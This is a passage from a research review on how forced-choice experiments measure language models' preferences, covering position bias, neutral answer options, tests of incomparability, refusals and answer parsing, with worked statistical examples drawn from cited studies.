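The evidence that reasoning removes the lock is mixed. Opus 4.8's extremity nearly doubled when the client changed, with reasoning off both before and after. Once the researchers enabled reasoning, the model used it on only 127 of 720 draws. Its locked dilemmas fell from seven to four, a small change given that coin tossing alone would produce about six. DeepSeek changed the most, but its client and reasoning setting changed at the same time.

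Some models can evidently follow the content of a dilemma without reasoning about it first. Won and colleagues found further evidence of this when they asked a later model, Claude Opus 5, the same dilemmas in English at five levels of reasoning effort. At the two lowest levels it never reasoned, yet its extremity was about 0.95 and it locked on at most one dilemma. At the highest level it reasoned on 22% of draws, and the results were almost the same.

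The client's added instructions may also have caused the lock. When the researchers gave the models a typical set of instructions for an AI agent through the raw API, Opus 4.8's choice frequencies moved by 0.17 on average and Sonnet 5's by 0.13. Instructions alone can therefore change the answers, but these didn't move Opus 4.8 towards the answers it had given through the original client, so the cause of the lock there remains unknown.

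These results cast doubt on the idea that a lock expresses indifference. If it does, DeepSeek's model was indifferent about all 18 dilemmas through one client and had clear preferences about most of them through another. Reasoning could have given an indifferent model preferences, and Won and colleagues don't claim that the answers with reasoning are the true ones. Still, exact indifference on 18 unrelated dilemmas would be a remarkable coincidence. It seems more likely that the model barely took the content into account through the first client. The data are also compatible with the model having had gaps in its preferences that reasoning closed, much as the graduate with two job offers might make up her mind after a weekend of thinking.

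In an appendix, Won and colleagues test whether the lock persists in later models. They use four Claude models with reasoning enabled at maximum effort, but only Opus 5 is newer than the models in the main study. Opus 5 locked on three dilemmas, and Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 locked on four each. Won and colleagues conclude that the lock doesn't disappear. But a model that tossed a coin on every dilemma would produce six locks, so by their own standard these lower counts don't establish a lock. The counts don't rule one out either, because these models chose firmly on most dilemmas and would therefore produce fewer than six by chance.

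### Estimating position as a term of its own

Instead of averaging the bias away, a researcher can estimate it. Statisticians have long done this with human judges, and *DIAL* (2026), which proposes a way of correcting language models that act as judges, traces the approach to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. In its simplest form the probability that the model answers "A" is

P(pick A) = σ(Δ + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

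Here Δ is the utility of the option shown as A minus that of the other option, and β is the bias towards "A". A negative β is a bias towards "B". The curve σ has nearly the same shape as the bell-curve formula in the Thurstonian model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses this equation with a single β for all pairs.

Suppose a model prefers the parrot to the kayak by 2 and has a bias of β = 6. Without the bias, it would choose the parrot with probability σ(2) = 0.88. The two orders give the following:

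- With the parrot as Option A, Δ = 2, and the model answers "A" with probability σ(8) = 0.9997. It almost always chooses the parrot.
- With the kayak as Option A, Δ = −2, and the model answers "A" with probability σ(4) = 0.982. It chooses the parrot only 1.8% of the time.

The average is ½(0.9997 + 0.018), or about 0.51. Order swapping stops the bias from favouring either outcome, but here it also hides a clear preference for the parrot. With a weaker bias of β = 1, the average would be 0.84, so order swapping does little harm when the bias is small.

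The same formula reproduces the car example. Let β = 5, and let the utility of the money minus that of the car be −8 at 1,000 dollars, −2 at 3,000 and 8 at 10,000. At every amount and in both orders, this agent has at least a 95% probability of giving the same letter as GPT-4o. Yet it isn't indifferent at 3,000 dollars, because without the bias it would choose the car 88% of the time.

Large position biases occur in practice. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines experiments in which language models chose between two texts. Across 27 runs, position determined the choice on between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Because every pair appeared in both orders, this bias pulled the results towards 0.5, as in the parrot example.

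A researcher who can see the model's internal scores can easily correct for position. The log-odds of "A" are Δ + β in one order and −Δ + β in the other, so Δ is half their difference and β is half their sum. In the parrot example, the log-odds are 8 and 4, which gives Δ = 2 and β = 6. Buchanan and Foster use this correction.

Detecting a preference despite position bias is much harder with sampled answers. With 20 draws in each order, the model in the parrot example would answer "A" all 40 times in about 69% of experiments. An indifferent model with the same bias would do so in about 91%. Forty "A"s are therefore very little evidence about whether the model has a preference. Estimating β from other pairs would help only if β is the same for this pair, and there are several reasons to doubt that it is.

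- The bias can depend on the questions. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats seven political science studies with AI judges, one model leaned towards the second statement in one study and showed almost no lean in another.
- It can also vary between runs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports two runs of the same comparison with GPT-3.5 on the same day, in which the model chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.
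- It may depend on how different the options are. When Buchanan and Foster gave the open model Qwen 3 (14B) two identical portfolios, its answers implied a β of about 7.6. One extra percentage point of expected return was worth about 0.63 on the same scale. If the bias were constant, the model would take the first portfolio even when the second offered up to about 12 points more. But Buchanan and Foster report that models follow position only when the portfolios are identical or nearly so.

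That last result suggests a rule for breaking ties more than a constant bias towards one position, which supports Mazeika and colleagues. It isn't conclusive, because an agent with incomplete preferences can also use such a rule.

Balanced designs offer some protection against a wrong β. *Interpretable Feature Discovery* calculates how far an item's score moves when β changes a little. If the item appears first as often as second, and all its comparisons carry similar weight, the effects of the change roughly cancel. But the weights become very unequal when the bias is strong. Each comparison's weight is proportional to P(1 − P), which in the parrot example is about 50 times larger in one order than in the other.

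*DIAL* points out that the design of the comparisons also matters. If the parrot always came first, a high utility for the parrot and a bias towards the first option would explain the answers equally well.

It is also unclear whether β reflects a preference for the letter or for the position. In the usual template "A" always comes first, so swapping the outcomes can't separate the two. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the question as unresolved and cites work which found that the letter matters more. But in *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model that chose between images kept favouring the first one after the researchers replaced the letters with arbitrary codes, so changing the labels will not remove this kind of bias. The model picked the first image in 52% of calls, when chance would give 28%.

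Even a perfect estimate of β would only separate position bias from the underlying preference. The formula, like the Thurstonian model, assumes that preferences have no gaps. The version in *LLMAdBench* (2026) adds a third term for how readily a judge declares a tie and estimates it separately from position bias, but this requires a question that allows "tie" as an answer.

### A check for position lock

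For researchers who keep to forced choice, Won and colleagues propose a five-step procedure that shows when a low extremity score is uninterpretable. It can't show whether a lock hides indifference, a gap or a preference.

1. Ask every question in both orders.
2. For each question, record whether the same letter has the majority in both orders.
3. Report the share of locked questions next to every extremity score, and never in place of it.
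4. Treat a low extremity score as uninterpretable until the data rule out a lock, within a tolerance chosen in advance. To do this, compare the uncertainty interval around the locked share with the chance floor. Failing to detect a lock doesn't show that there is none.
5. If a substantial share of the questions is locked, also report extremity for the unlocked ones. This figure can't replace the overall score, because selecting the questions where the model chose the same side in both orders pushes it up. With 20 draws per order, even a coin-tossing model would score about 0.21 on such questions, against 0.125 overall. Opus 4.8's 0.62 is far above that, so its firmness on those seven dilemmas is more than an effect of the selection.

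## What happens when a neutral answer is offered

Some studies add a neutral option to the prompt so that a model can report that it prefers neither outcome, but others do not. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), for instance, models had to reply with the label of one of two items, and the software discarded any other reply. When studies did offer a neutral option, some models chose it every time and others almost never, and both the subject and the wording affected how often they chose it.

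### What each neutral option reports

Suppose the graduate with offers from an insurer and a museum has to describe her attitude on a questionnaire. Her possible neutral answers commit her to different things:

- "They are equally good" reports indifference. If it is true, a raise of 100 dollars from the insurer should settle the matter.
- "It depends" reports missing context. Perhaps she would take the museum job if it were in her home town, in which case a researcher who tells her the location should get a definite choice.
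- "I can't compare them" reports a gap. She may know everything about both jobs and still be torn, and a small raise need not help.
- "I have no preference" is ambiguous. It is true if she is indifferent and also true if she has a gap.

Even the clearer labels can mislead. Someone may also say "it depends" when she knows all the facts but can't settle how to weigh pay against interesting work, in which case she is describing a gap in her preferences. "I can't decide" is even harder to interpret, because someone with a complete ranking might say it before working the ranking out. Researchers sometimes combine several of these wordings into a single option, and then can't tell which one a respondent meant.

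### Eleven countries, with and without a midpoint

Mazeika and colleagues forced models to choose between saving some number of people from one country and some number from another, and used the choices to estimate exchange rates between human lives. They concluded that GPT-4o values lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the lack of a neutral option had contributed to this result. They kept the original prompt's opening line and question but replaced the A/B answer with a rating scale. Each option saved the life of one person from a named country. A 5-point scale ran from "Strongly prefer Option A" through "No preference" to "Strongly prefer Option B", and a 4-point scale left out the midpoint. GPT-4o rated all 55 pairs of 11 countries on both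 scales, in both directions and three times each, for a total of 330 ratings per scale.

On the 5-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison, so every country scored exactly 0.50. On the 4-point scale, which lacks that option, the scores differed and produced a ranking of countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o values the lives equally when it can give a neutral answer, and that the forced ranking shouldn't count as evidence of a deep bias.

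The second conclusion is safer than the first. "No preference" is the ambiguous wording, and at least three attitudes would produce this pattern:

- GPT-4o might be indifferent. Its forced ratings should then average out to about 0.50 for each country, apart from noise. That noise isn't negligible. Each country's score averages 60 ratings, and if GPT-4o picked among the four points at random, a typical country would land about 0.05 away from 0.50. Khan and colleagues don't test whether their ranking is more than this, although Mazeika and colleagues also found unequal values, which makes pure noise less likely.
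- It might have a faint preference. A model that leans slightly towards one country could reasonably find "No preference" more accurate than "Somewhat prefer".
- It might have a gap, along with a habit that settles the choice when it has to pick a side.

The case study also has limits as a reply to Mazeika and colleagues. It covers one model, now old, and one subject on which a model has an obvious reason to stay neutral. It weighs one life against one life and averages the ratings, while the original study varied the numbers and derived exchange rates from fitted utility curves. It also uses a rating scale instead of an A/B question, and Khan and colleagues show elsewhere in the same paper that the length of a scale itself affects ratings. When models rated job applicants' cover letters on scales of 4, 5 and 6 points, the ratings shifted significantly on five of the six cultural dimensions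 examined. The ratings were generally more spread out or extreme on the 6-point scale than on the 4-point scale, though neither has a midpoint. Adding "No preference" as a third answer to the original A/B prompt would be a cleaner test.

### Twenty-four models and sixteen values

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, offered neutral options to many more models. They tested whether the values a model endorses in the abstract match its choices in concrete situations. They used 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, from LitmusValues, an earlier benchmark whose values came from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

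The researchers ranked the values twice for each of 24 models. For the stated ranking, they asked the model which of two values should take priority in a conflict, covering every pair in both orders and in five wordings. They ranked each value by the share of its comparisons it won. For the other ranking, they gave the model 3,000 dilemmas in which it had to choose between two actions, for example as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. The values behind the chosen action each scored a win over the values behind the rejected one. The researchers turned these wins and losses into a ranking using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. They sampled every answer at temperature zero.

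They ran both parts as forced choices and also with two added answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". In most prompts, "Depends" is worded as "It depends" followed by "cannot decide", so one answer covers missing context, a gap and an unfinished decision.

When models were allowed to answer neutrally, they did so in 48.2% to 100% of the stated comparisons, depending on the model. Mahajan and colleagues excluded these answers from the rankings, because so many ties would leave too little order to compare. Coverage, the share of comparisons whose answers they kept, was therefore at most about 52%. Models also differed in which neutral answer they chose. Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends", while Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases. Taken at face value, "Depends" means that more context is needed and "Equal Preference" means indifference, so a single neutral rate would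 hide this difference.

To compare the two rankings, Mahajan and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places by which a value's position differs between the rankings and n is the number of values, here 16. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones. The results depended heavily on where the neutral options appeared:

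| Stated comparisons | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral options offered | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral options offered | Neutral options offered | Near zero or negative for many models |

For 16 values, a correlation of 0.2 means that a value's positions in the two rankings typically differ by nearly six places, only slightly less than the six and a half expected if the rankings were unrelated. At 0.7, they typically differ by about three and a half.

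### What the higher correlation shows

Mahajan and colleagues argue that neutral answers filter out weak or indeterminate comparisons. If a model's forced answers on those pairs are close to arbitrary, leaving them out should produce a ranking that predicts its choices better. A sceptic could reply that almost any analysis looks better when the hard cases are left out.

That reply is weaker here than it would usually be, because the dilemmas are still forced choices in the second condition, so the ranking to be predicted still includes its hard cases. The stated ranking moved closer to this unchanged target. Having fewer answers probably wouldn't cause that by itself, since keeping a random subset of the answers should make the stated ranking noisier.

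But the neutral options may have changed more than the selection of pairs. With four options instead of two, a model might also give different answers on the pairs where it still picks a side. The wording may have changed as well, since Mahajan and colleagues describe the forced baseline as a reproduction of the earlier benchmark's protocol. The win rates are also no longer directly comparable. If a model prefers truthfulness to creativity but is neutral between truthfulness and everything else, truthfulness has a win rate of 100% even though it beat only creativity.

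The forced answers could help to settle this. A researcher could keep only the forced answers for pairs on which the model later picked a side, and rank the values again. If the correlation for Llama-3.1-405B rose to about 0.7, the neutral answers would have identified the pairs on which its forced answers were misleading. If it stayed at about 0.2, the new format would explain most of the difference. Dropping an equal number of pairs at random would provide a baseline.

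Even a clear success would show only that a model gives neutral answers on the pairs where its forced answers poorly predict what it does elsewhere. On those pairs, the model could be indifferent, have a preferential gap, or have a preference too weak to hold in other settings.

The collapse in the third condition needs a separate explanation, because if neutral answers only marked arbitrary choices, excluding them from the dilemmas should have helped too. One problem is a shortage of data. Mahajan and colleagues left out models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model that was neutral on 98% of the dilemmas would still be included, with only 60 dilemmas left to rank 16 values. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 16 items also varies by chance, by about 0.26 in either direction, so some negative figures are expected. A model may also pick a side mainly in dilemmas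 where one action is plainly unacceptable, and these may reveal little about how it ranks values in general.

Mahajan and colleagues interpret the high neutral rates as a sign that many models have no clean ranking of values in concrete situations. This is close to a claim of incompleteness, and the dilemmas support it better than the abstract questions do. "It depends" is a sensible answer to whether privacy should outrank security, because the question leaves out nearly everything relevant. A dilemma describes a situation, so missing context is less likely to explain a "Depends" answer, though no story supplies every detail. The correlation can't support the claim because it excludes the neutral answers on which the claim rests. Mahajan and colleagues recommend that future studies model neutrality instead of discarding it.

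Mahajan and colleagues also tested whether models would act on their own filtered rankings. They placed each model's stated ranking in its instructions, told it to follow the ranking strictly, and gave it the dilemmas again. Agreement improved modestly for a few models, such as Gemma-3-4B, but fell for many others, including consistently for the Claude models. This casts some doubt on whether the filtered ranking is a settled hierarchy that guides the model's choices, though applying 16 ranked rules at once may also just be difficult. They cite earlier work in which the same technique improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six.

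### Neutral answers as an easy way out

Mahajan and colleagues justify excluding neutral answers by citing the survey researcher Jon Krosnick, who in 1991 described how people "satisfice" when they answer surveys. A careful answer requires understanding the question, recalling what is relevant, and combining it into a judgement. When this is too much work, some people settle for an answer that seems good enough. They may do part of the work and take the first reasonable option, or do none of it and reply that they don't know, endorse the status quo, or give everything on a list the same rating. A midpoint attracts such people because it is easy to defend and requires no thought about either side.

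*Satisficing*, a paper on how people cope with the demands of survey questions, reports that this habit can also dramatically distort the correlations between answers. If some people choose the midpoint on every question, for example, their answers will match across questions even if their opinions don't.

The two justifications for dropping neutral answers are hard to reconcile. If a neutral answer is a shortcut, it reveals little about the respondent's preferences, so a researcher loses little by discarding it. But if it expresses an indeterminate preference, as Mahajan and colleagues believe, discarding it removes the cases that bear on whether preferences are complete.

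It isn't obvious that language models satisfice. A model that answers with a single letter does the same amount of computation whether the letter stands for a preference or for "No preference", so a neutral answer saves it no effort. A model that reasons before it answers could save some. A model might also have learned in training that a noncommittal reply is usually acceptable. The resulting neutral answers would look much like satisficing, because they should appear whatever the options are, and perhaps more often when the question is hard.

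The first of these predictions fails in several experiments. Khan and colleagues also asked five models, including GPT-4o, to compare pairs of cover letters on a 5-point scale with the same "No preference" midpoint. These ratings varied widely and were not concentrated at the midpoint.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) is an even clearer counterexample. The researchers described two patients who needed the same kidney and differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents, then asked models which should receive it. In one version, the model could answer "Flip a coin". People chose the coin fairly often across the scenarios, but the models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than any other model, but still much less than people did.

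Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin with four other answers: that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that the two are too similar, or that the model needs more information. Each reflects a different reason for indecision, and only the last clearly indicates missing context. The models still rarely chose these answers, although the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did.

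GPT-4o was neutral every time when the people to be saved differed in nationality, and hardly ever when they differed in age or drinking, so it evidently doesn't choose the neutral option automatically. A plausible explanation is that it treats age, but not nationality, as relevant to whose life to save. The comparison isn't exact, because flipping a coin is a way to decide, while "No preference" is a report about preferences. The models in the kidney study could also see their own earlier answers, so they may have picked a side partly to be consistent.

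How often a model chooses a neutral option is also a poor guide to whether it does so in the right cases. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions, some of which were decisions to flip a coin, and the models began to choose coin flips too. But more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had.

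### Whether models can recognise incomparable options

A neutral label is useful only if the model applies it correctly, and there is no answer key for a model's own preferences. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, created one by asking about an imaginary agent. They gave models a list of the agent's preferences between pairs of items from a set of 100. A chain of these preferences, such as a over b and b over c, determines how the items at its ends compare (here, a over c). If no chain links two items in either direction, the list leaves them incomparable.

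They tested four models, with 30 questions of each type. In one format the model answered freely, and in the other it chose from options that included "There is insufficient information to decide". These are the shares of correct answers for lists of 150 stated preferences, where the linked items were connected by a chain of length nine:

| Model | Linked, free answer | Linked, multiple choice | Unlinked, free answer | Unlinked, multiple choice |
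|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model that always chose "insufficient information" would score 1.00 on the unlinked pairs (the last column) and zero on the linked pairs, for an average of 0.50. In the multiple-choice format, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B both average 0.55, so their perfect scores on unlinked pairs are very little evidence that they grasp incomparability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages about 0.67. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably chose the neutral option when it was correct and avoided it when it wasn't.

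GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B seem to understand the concept, because with lists of only 50 stated preferences they answered every free-form question about linked and unlinked pairs correctly. They have trouble finding the chain in longer lists. With 150 stated preferences, GPT-5.2's accuracy on linked pairs rises from 0.17 for chains of nine to 0.80 for chains of five and 1.00 for chains of three. According to Hosseini and colleagues, these models search incompletely and conclude too early that the items are incomparable. This fits the second prediction of satisficing, that neutral answers become more common as the question gets harder. A model asked about its own preferences between two complicated outcomes could make the same mistake, and report a gap in its preferences when it just hasn't worked out its ranking.

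Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake in free answers, stating preferences between items that no chain linked. Claude's choice was usually based on how many other items each one beat or lost to. In 40% of the Gemini cases that Hosseini and colleagues classified, the output stated that no chain existed but still named a preferred item. A researcher who recorded only the final answer would have missed that statement.

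Models did much worse with bundles of items. Suppose someone ranks pizza first, sushi second, burgers third and tiramisu fourth. That ranking doesn't determine whether she would prefer pizza and tiramisu to sushi and burgers, because the first bundle contains both her favourite and her least favourite item. Hosseini and colleagues asked about such pairs and told the models that they could answer "Can't decide". No model did so more than 20% of the time. In at least 80% of cases, they chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, usually without mentioning that they were assuming a rule. They did this even when that bundle contained only one item and the other contained about 20.

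This is the same kind of habit as the graduate's rule of taking the better-paid job whenever she is torn, except that here we know the choices go beyond the preferences the models were given.

Models were better at identifying missing information than incomparability. When a question was about an item missing from the ranking, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified the answer as unknown in 33% to 53% of cases, depending on how the researchers presented the ranking. In the same experiment, they identified incomparable bundles correctly in at most 2% of cases. Models may therefore be better at using "depends" correctly than "cannot compare".

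Another of these tasks shows what can happen when a neutral answer is removed, this time in a case where the truth is known. Hosseini and colleagues gave models a ranking in which several items were tied around, say, fifth place, and asked whether one of the tied items belonged to the agent's top five. The ranking doesn't determine the answer. When GPT-5.2 could answer "uncertain", it did so 63% of the time and answered "yes" the other 37%. When it could answer only "yes" or "no", it answered "yes" 90% of the time. The second prompt also asked for a list of the top items first, so the lack of a neutral option wasn't the only change. Someone who saw only the second set of answers would infer a firm "yes" to a question that has no answer. Khan and colleagues suspected the same error in the ranking of countries.

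In these tests, "insufficient information" describes what the list reveals, and the imaginary agent might well have a preference that the list omits. A model could therefore use that label perfectly and still confuse a preference gap with indifference. A more informative test would describe an agent's preferences completely, including some pairs that it ranks as exactly equal and others that it can't compare, and would offer "equal" and "cannot compare" as separate answers. If a model confused the two in that test, a researcher would have little reason to trust it to distinguish them in its own preferences.

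## Refusals and other missing answers

A model can also refuse to choose when the question has no option to abstain. Researchers often drop such replies or use a format in which the model can't give them. Both practices can make a model's preferences look more complete than they are, because the missing answers may be for pairs that the model can't rank.

### Why models refuse

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no midpoint. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. When Röttger and colleagues tested ten models, all now old, without such prompts, three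 of the four GPT models gave no valid answers and the fourth gave one. Even the most compliant model, from Mistral, gave no valid answer about a quarter of the time.

They then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, typically because it was an AI. It argued for both sides in 63 and for one side in 22, and flatly refused to answer in only six.

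A model that declines to choose may give any of several reasons, and most of them have little to do with completeness.

A model may refuse to choose because it objects to the options. Suppose a graduate gets job offers from a cigarette maker and an arms dealer and turns both down. She may still be sure which is worse. Her refusal shows that she would rather have neither job, but not how she ranks the two.

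A model may respond that the decision isn't its to make. This reason concerns authority, so it doesn't show whether the model has a preference. A judge who steps aside because she knows the defendant can still have a firm view of his guilt.

A model may also reply that answering with a single letter would distort a judgement that depends on the situation. This reply is relevant to completeness, but it is as ambiguous as "it depends".

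Finally, a model may deny having preferences at all. Taken literally, that would be the most extreme form of incompleteness, with a gap between every two options. But the denial is weak evidence. If the model gives it whatever the options are, it provides no information about any particular pair, and the model may simply have learned the phrase in training. Of the 100 replies that Röttger and colleagues read, 95 contained the denial and 22 argued for one side only, so at least 17 did both. Arguing for one side doesn't prove that a model prefers it, but it is another reason to doubt that the model has no view.

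### Refusals depend on the instructions

Won and colleagues tried to prevent one kind of refusal by writing their 18 dilemmas so that the person in each of them was entitled to decide. Claude Opus 4.8 objected on that ground anyway. It also replied that one letter would distort a judgement that depends on the situation. How often it refused depended on how the researchers reached it:

| Condition | Refusals by Opus 4.8, of 720 |
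|---|---|
| Subscription client | 0 |
| Raw API | 74 |
| Raw API, later run | 85 |
| Raw API, same later run, with instructions for an AI agent | 0 |
| Raw API, dilemmas in English | about 37 |

The two arms of the later run differ only in the added instructions, so the instructions must have removed the refusals, though it is less clear how. The model may have accepted that it was entitled to decide, which would remove one of its reasons for refusing, or it may just have become more obedient. In either case, a researcher who tested only the version with instructions would see 720 choices and no sign that the same model sometimes refuses to choose.

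The other three Anthropic models, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5, refused none of the Korean dilemmas through the raw API, though Fable 5 refused 0.6% in English. But a client's instructions don't always reduce refusals. Haiku 4.5 answered everything through the raw API but refused one dilemma most of the time through the subscription client.

Pressing a model harder for an answer can also backfire. Röttger and colleagues tried four instructions of increasing force, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but not with those that mentioned bad consequences. The GPT-4 models gave almost no valid answers under any of the four. GPT-3.5 was easily pressured into answering. One version gave a single valid answer without pressure and 61 out of 62 when told that the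 user's job was at stake.

Those 61 forced answers seem to reflect a stable lean on most propositions and an arbitrary choice on a large minority, but a single forced answer doesn't show which it is. Röttger and colleagues reworded the question in ten ways, for instance by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "thoughts". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. For example, it agreed under one wording that sex outside marriage is usually immoral and disagreed under another. It didn't contradict itself on the other 39, whereas a model that chose at random between agreeing and disagreeing would almost always do so at least once in ten wordings.

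### Formats that rule out a refusal

An instruction only discourages refusals, but some formats make them impossible. Structured output, for example, restricts the model to text that fits a template, such as a data field whose value must be "A" or "B". At each step the software discards every fragment of text that would break the template and draws from the rest, so the model can't refuse, no matter how highly it scores a refusal.

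Another is to skip the reply altogether and read the model's probabilities for the two letters. The researcher then rescales them so that they add up to 1:

share for "A" = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Suppose a model is about to answer "I can't choose between these". It might give the word "I" a probability of 91%, the letter "A" 6% and the letter "B" 3%. Rescaling the two letters' probabilities to add up to 100% gives "A" a share of 67%, the same as for a model that never refuses and answers "A" two-thirds of the time. The two models' answers would also be indistinguishable if both had to use structured output. If they could reply freely, the first would refuse about 91 times in 100. Researchers can show this difference by reporting P(A) + P(B), here 0.09, next to the share, using numbers they already have. A low sum means that the model was probably going to write something other than a choice.

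A small experiment with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared free-text replies with structured ones. The models were asked which of two tasks they wanted to do, from a set of twelve that ranged from writing a short poem to engineering a lethal virus. Both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks in free text, but the structured format required them to name one. The models rated the same tasks above doing nothing in both formats, but the sizes of the ratings differed, in some cases by more than sampling error would explain. Refusals account for part of this difference, because they left few comparisons between harmful tasks. The free-text format also let the models reason before they chose.

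A forced choice between two harmful tasks is hard to interpret. A graduate who turned down jobs with both a cigarette maker and an arms dealer could say which was worse if pressed, and a model might likewise have a real ranking of harms that it gives only when forced to choose. Or it might fill the template with an arbitrary letter. Presenting the options in both orders would at least show whether their content affected the choice.

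The format can also change whether a model complies with a request. Won and colleagues cite *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), in which Chen and colleagues found that models complied with constrained multiple-choice prompts and made choices that violated policy. Open-ended prompts did not have this effect. A constrained choice is therefore a poor guide to what the model does when it can write freely.

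### Letters extracted from refusals

A refusal may be recorded as a choice. A program usually reads the replies, and a loosely written one accepts any "A" or "B" it finds. Haiku 4.5 sometimes replied "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". A program that takes the first option letter in that sentence records "A" whichever order the options are shown in, so the refusals look like a position lock.

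Won and colleagues' program counted refusals and hedges as choices. On a dilemma between pleasure and discipline, 26 of the 39 replies collected from Haiku through the client were refusals or hedges, but the program extracted a letter from each, and the dilemma counted as locked. The researchers later adopted a stricter rule, under which a reply counts as a choice only if it begins with "A" or "B". That left 13 valid answers, and the dilemma no longer counted as locked. Haiku's extremity over all 18 dilemmas rose only from 0.73 to 0.77, so someone who looked only at the overall score would hardly have noticed the error.

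A different parsing fault had a much larger effect. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an extremity of 0.11, which would have made it the second least decisive of the nine models. When the researchers collected the answers again without the fault, the figure was 0.80. They could trace the problem only because they had stored every reply in full, not just the letters.

Strict rules can also record English refusals as choices. A rule that reads only the first letter would count "As an AI, I have no preferences" as A and "Both options are harmful" as B. Requiring the letter to stand alone isn't enough either, because a model might reply "A single letter can't capture this". If the prompt asks for one letter, the safest rule is to accept only replies that consist of a single option letter. For longer replies, researchers can have a second language model classify them, as Mahajan and colleagues did with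 GPT-4o mini. The classifier then needs a category for refusals, or it will have to put them in the wrong one.

### What dropping refusals does to the result

Suppose a researcher asks a model about many pairs and the model refuses a share r of them. Call a pair comparable if the model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Let c be the comparable share of the pairs it answered, and q the comparable share of those it refused. The completeness of its preferences over all the pairs is then

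C = (1 − r)c + rq.

Nobody observes q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The data therefore establish only that

(1 − r)c ≤ C ≤ (1 − r)c + r.

If the model refuses 10% of the pairs and every other pair is comparable, completeness lies between 90% and 100%. The distance between the bounds is always r, the share of missing pairs, so better coverage is the only thing that narrows it without further assumptions. (The bounds allow only for the refusals, not for gaps that forced choices hide.)

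A researcher who drops the refusals reports c, the share of answered pairs that are comparable, which is 100% here. This equals true completeness only if q, the share of refused pairs that are comparable, is the same as c. Otherwise the error is r(c − q), where r is the share of all pairs that the model refused. If r is 10% and q is 30%, true completeness is 93%, seven points below the reported figure. If the model had refused at random, dropping the refusals would not bias the result.

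The reason for a refusal can indicate how q compares with c. A refusal on the grounds that the model isn't entitled to decide gives no particular reason to think it can't rank the options, so q may be close to c. If the refusal is on the grounds that a one-letter answer would distort the model's judgement, q could easily be lower. Researchers who record the reasons can report these two groups of missing pairs separately.

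Refusals cluster on certain pairs, but that doesn't prove those pairs are hard to rank. Won and colleagues dropped 40 of Haiku's replies under the strict rule, and 26 came from one of the 18 dilemmas. In one reply to that dilemma, Haiku said it was an AI and not a person, which suggests it thought a question about pleasure and discipline didn't apply to it. In the experiment with GPT-5 mini and Haiku, refusals were concentrated on pairs of harmful tasks, where the models had an obvious objection to both options.

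Missing answers also make the result for a single pair less certain. If 26 of 39 replies are missing, the choice frequency for an option could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, even if the other 13 replies all favor it. Whenever a model refuses more than half the time, the range includes 50%, so the remaining answers can't show which option it would choose more often if it always answered.

Sometimes the bounds are tight enough to settle whether refusals explain a difference between two results. The extremity of Opus 4.8 was 0.34 through the client and 0.66 through the raw API, and the second figure leaves out the 74 refusals. Even if the model refused the hard cases, leaving them out can't account for the whole difference. Each missing answer can lower the extremity by at most 2/720 and raise it by at most 1/720, so if the model had answered every time, its extremity would have been between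 about 0.45 and 0.76, still well above 0.34.

### Opting out as a ranked option

A researcher can make "do nothing" one of the options, instead of waiting for refusals, and see what the model prefers to it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 and published the results in May 2025 in the system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The researchers gave the model pairs of tasks that varied in difficulty, topic and likely impact, and told it to complete whichever it preferred. Some tasks were ways to opt out, such as "Do nothing" or "Discontinue this interaction".

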